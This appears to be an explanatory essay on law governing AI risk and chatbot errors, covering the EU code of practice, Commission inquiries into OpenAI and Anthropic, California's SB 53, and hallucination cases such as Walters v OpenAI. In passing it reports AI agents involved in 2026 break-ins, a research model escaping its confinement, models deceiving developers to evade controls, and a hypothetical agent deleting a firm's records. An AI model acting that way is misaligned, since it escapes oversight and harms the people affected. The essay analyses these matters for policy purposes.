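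A company that signs the code must write a safety framework and notify the Commission's AI Office of it. For each systemic risk, the company then has to:

1. define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached;
2. explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method ensures that it is;
3. apply the criteria with a safety margin;
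4. continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary.

The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests understated its abilities, and that users will get around the safeguards. Companies should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and users raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 percentage points after assessment by writing better prompts. A company with a sensible margin would treat a score of 45% as reaching the tier.

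This goes further than most company frameworks did before the code. Signatories must also write down the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail, and OpenAI makes the same commitment in its governance framework. The code's rule on whether to proceed makes no exception for a company whose rivals are ahead, whereas Anthropic's own policy on delays does. But the code sets no maximum probability of harm. Each signatory chooses its own criteria and may express its estimate in words, such as "moderate", so two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both comply.

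In the code, Samwald and colleagues list the tendency to "hallucinate" and "lack of performance reliability" among the propensities that may be sources of systemic risk. Hallucination is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A company therefore has to consider whether false statements could cause a systemic risk, but it may conclude that they could not.

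A wrong drug dose repeated in a thousand hospitals might count as a systemic risk because of its reach. The code isn't limited to single incidents, and it lists major accidents and risks to public health among the things that companies should consider. However, a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small, cheap models hallucinate too, so a company could argue that the danger isn't specific to its own model. The best reply is probably that hospitals would trust only a very capable model with drug doses, but no court has decided the point.

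### The Commission's first moves

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. An information request is not an accusation, but a company can be fined for a false or misleading answer, and the Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.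 Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The summer's break-ins then became the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had since changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

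The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This lack of knowledge seriously limits any reporting rule. OpenAI could not have reported its part in the July break-in before the victim announced the intrusion, because it only learned of its part afterwards.

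It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model still being tested. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports their argument that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

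The official's reading is a reasonable way to bring the worst failures under the law, but it has the odd result that the law would have covered OpenAI's research model only after its confinement failed, and not while the company was deciding how well to confine it. The code partly fills this gap because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to manage risk during development as well.

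In November Virkkunen was still calling a formal investigation a possible next step, although some news outlets described the October questions as an investigation. On 4 December Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI are expected to face investigative proceedings.

### Disclosure in California

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first US state law designed for potentially catastrophic AI risks. Large developers must publish a safety framework and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers.

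SB 53 replaced a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed a year earlier. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have safety protocols and the ability to shut the model down fully. It would also have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 30% of the cost of the computing power used for a model. SB 53 has none of these pre-training requirements and allows 15 days for most incident reports. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes.

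SB 53 does not set a level of acceptable risk. But a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, so promises that used to be voluntary now have legal force. Precise promises are the easiest to enforce, and many companies have hedged theirs with phrases such as "may consider". A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gives companies some incentive to promise less.

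Its definitions also leave out most of the errors that models make. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report four kinds of incident: harm from a catastrophic risk; tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control that leads to death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to fit the last category to be reportable, and it is not clear that it does.

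Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" when several companies have already said that their models may make biological threats more likely. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found that it matched them only partially or vaguely.

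A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), makes the best case for the law. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. The companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. On this view, SB 53 is mainly a way to collect the information that a stricter law would need.

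This is a decent argument, but so far California relies much more on trust than on verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that the state still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort the incident reports. Experts who could do this work are scarce and in wide demand. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

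### Other states

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which the Carnegie report says were inspired by California's SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that standard of care, a court could have found that a company acted unlawfully even if it had disclosed everything. The state dropped the ban when it brought the law closer to California's.

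As introduced in 2025, SB 813, another Californian bill, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. This could give companies a strong reason to meet a standard that experts keep up to date. But certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, and injured people could then lose their claims because of a certificate that meant little. The bill would also have relied on certifiers to judge whether a model is safe enough, which nobody yet has a reliable way to do.

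CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state laws, foreign laws and company policies roughly agree but still differ on key definitions and scope. A small difference in a definition can determine whether a developer has to report an incident.

### Voluntary rules in Washington

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical guidance for American industry, published a profile of the risks of generative AI. Its twelve risks include "confabulation", meaning confidently stated but false content, and help with chemical and biological weapons. The profile is unusual in covering both ordinary falsehoods and potential catastrophes. It suggests measures such as checking a model's sources, but it sets no maximum error rate, and companies are free to ignore it.

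On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord could improve on current practice, since most of the frameworks SaferAI assessed had no role for internal auditors. However, no court can enforce it, and if an auditor checks a company against the company's own framework, the audit will show whether the company followed that framework without establishing that the model is safe.

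The White House has also discussed a framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Under it, the White House asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. It doesn't plan to publish the details. A Semafor columnist defends the secrecy, arguing that there isn't much to hide yet because nobody knows how to certify a model as "safe", just as nobody knew how to make flying safe in the 1920s. The columnist may be right about the science, but the government could still publish what counts as a pass without revealing the attacks it uses in the tests.

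### The radio host and the invented lawsuit

Courts deal with much more ordinary errors. In the best-known American case, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the suit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

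The judge gave three reasons, any one of which would have been enough, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the reply as a statement of fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it met the higher standard of fault for statements about public figures.
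- He had not shown any damages that he could recover.

Warnings mattered a lot to the first reason, but so did other facts. Riehl knew that chatbots hallucinate and had seen several of OpenAI's disclaimers. He was also on the foundation's board, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), so he was well placed to notice that the claim was odd. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) puts equal weight on Riehl's admission that he had not believed the claim. The case would be much harder if a reader saw the same warnings but knew nothing about the foundation and repeated the story to thousands of people.

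The second reason matters most to AI developers. Walters's lawyer argued that a careful company would not have released a system that invents accusations. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for any mistake, however careful it had been, which is not the standard for negligence. Walters needed to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and he hadn't. American negligence law therefore allows for unavoidable errors, but the standard may rise. If most developers adopted a cheap check that caught invented accusations, a company without one would look careless.

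Tedone thinks an English court might well reach the same result, because a claimant there must show serious harm to their reputation, and a statement does little harm when its only reader doesn't believe it. But she expects disclaimers to become less effective as people trust AI more. This seems right, because a company that advertises its model as good enough for medical and legal work will find it hard to argue that no reasonable person would believe the model's output.

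### Cases where a warning counted for less

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, after its chatbot misinformed him about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, was told that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

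The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It also rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it had failed to take reasonable care over what it told a customer, who relied on it and lost money. Moffatt used the chatbot in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so it may not have been a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology.

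The two cases can be reconciled because Riehl did not believe the false statement he was given and lost nothing, while Moffatt believed his and paid for a ticket. A warning protects a company mainly when it makes reliance unreasonable, and it is hard for a company to tell customers not to rely on its own customer service.

German law can be stricter. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely wrote on the social network X that Campact, a campaign group, was funded by taxpayers. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. A court can issue this kind of injunction even if the company was careful. It forbids the company to repeat the statement, so it comes closer than any of the other rulings to requiring no errors, though only for a single claim. A developer can filter out one false claim but would struggle to filter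 out every one that its model might make.

Some disputes end without a court ruling. The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and the company settled in August 2025. A settlement may compensate the plaintiff, but it gives other developers no guidance on what the company should have done.

When professionals rely on false output, courts have tended to hold the professionals responsible. In June 2025, the High Court in London considered two cases in which lawyers had cited rulings that did not exist. In one of them, 18 of the 45 citations were to invented rulings. The court warned that lawyers who fail to check their citations risk sanctions as severe as contempt proceedings. Holding lawyers responsible makes sense because checking citations is part of their job, but it gives the developer little legal reason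 to reduce the errors.

### Invented facts about real people

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and an organisation must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase data that are not. The person concerned doesn't have to prove damage to their reputation.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this rule against OpenAI twice. In April 2024, it complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the date, only block it. In March 2025, it complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. ChatGPT had produced a false story that he murdered two of his sons and went to prison for 21 years, mixed with true details such as his home town. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the claim and to fine the company.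 It argued that a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not cancel the duty to be accurate.

The first complaint concerned a birthday, the kind of fact that Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers. But the theorem is a weak defence, because a model could avoid giving a false date, and so avoid breaching any duty, by saying "I don't know". If regulators accept noyb's argument, developers will have a legal reason to make their models abstain on personal facts, even if this lowers their accuracy scores.

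### What insurers will cover

A business that can't eliminate errors may be able to insure against them, but insurers disagree about whether to take on the risk. Since January 2026, standard wording has been available that lets American insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. A company's ordinary policy may therefore not cover its chatbot.

Others sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by chatbots and other AI tools. Armilla assesses the tool beforehand, and the policy pays if the tool performs worse than expected. If Armilla expects a chatbot to answer 95% of questions correctly and it later answers only 85% correctly, the policy could cover losses from the decline. The insured company would still bear the cost of the errors expected on 5% of questions.

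This is a sensible way to insure an unreliable product, because the insurer needs a measured failure rate before it can set a price. It would be hard to extend to catastrophic risks because their rate is hard to measure, and no insurer could pay for the losses anyway.

### Between catastrophe and a single lie

Laws about safety frameworks are meant to prevent disasters, and they mostly let companies decide what is safe enough. Laws about individual statements apply only after a false statement has hurt somebody, and then a court or regulator decides.

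| Rule | What it requires | Does it cover a false answer from a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Acceptable residual risk and appropriate accuracy | Only in a high-risk use, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Risk that is acceptable under the company's own criteria | Only as a possible source of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, and keeping to the company's own framework | Only if it could contribute to a catastrophe |
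| White House accord | Controls and audits, with no legal force | No specific rule |
| GDPR | Every reasonable step to correct false personal data | Yes, if it concerns an identifiable person |
| Defamation in Georgia | Reasonable care, or less for statements about public figures | Yes, if a reader could take it as fact and it does damage |
| Negligent misrepresentation in Canada | Reasonable care towards people who rely on the statement | Yes, if the person relied on it and lost by it |

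Many errors fall between the two. Suppose a popular chatbot gets a tax rule wrong, and two million people each lose $50 by following its advice. The total loss is $100 million, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, and it does not come from a single incident in the usual sense. The advice defames nobody and contains no personal data. Hardly anyone would sue over $50, and in a group lawsuit the company would point to its warnings. Unauthorised actions can fall into the same gap. An agent that deletes a firm's records may seriously harm that firm without coming close to the definition of a catastrophe, and the firm would have to rely on its contract or prove negligence.

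A revised EU directive on product liability will close part of the gap for physical harm. It treats software as a product, and member states have to apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. A family whose relative died from a wrong drug dose recommended by a chatbot might therefore have a claim, regardless of what the developer's framework said about catastrophes.

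Even this is uncertain, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed an inaccurate health tip that injured a reader. The tip said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. The family would reply that the fault lies in the software that produced the answer, and courts have not yet settled the question. The directive would not cover the tax advice, because it applies to injury, damaged property and lost data but not to financial loss alone.
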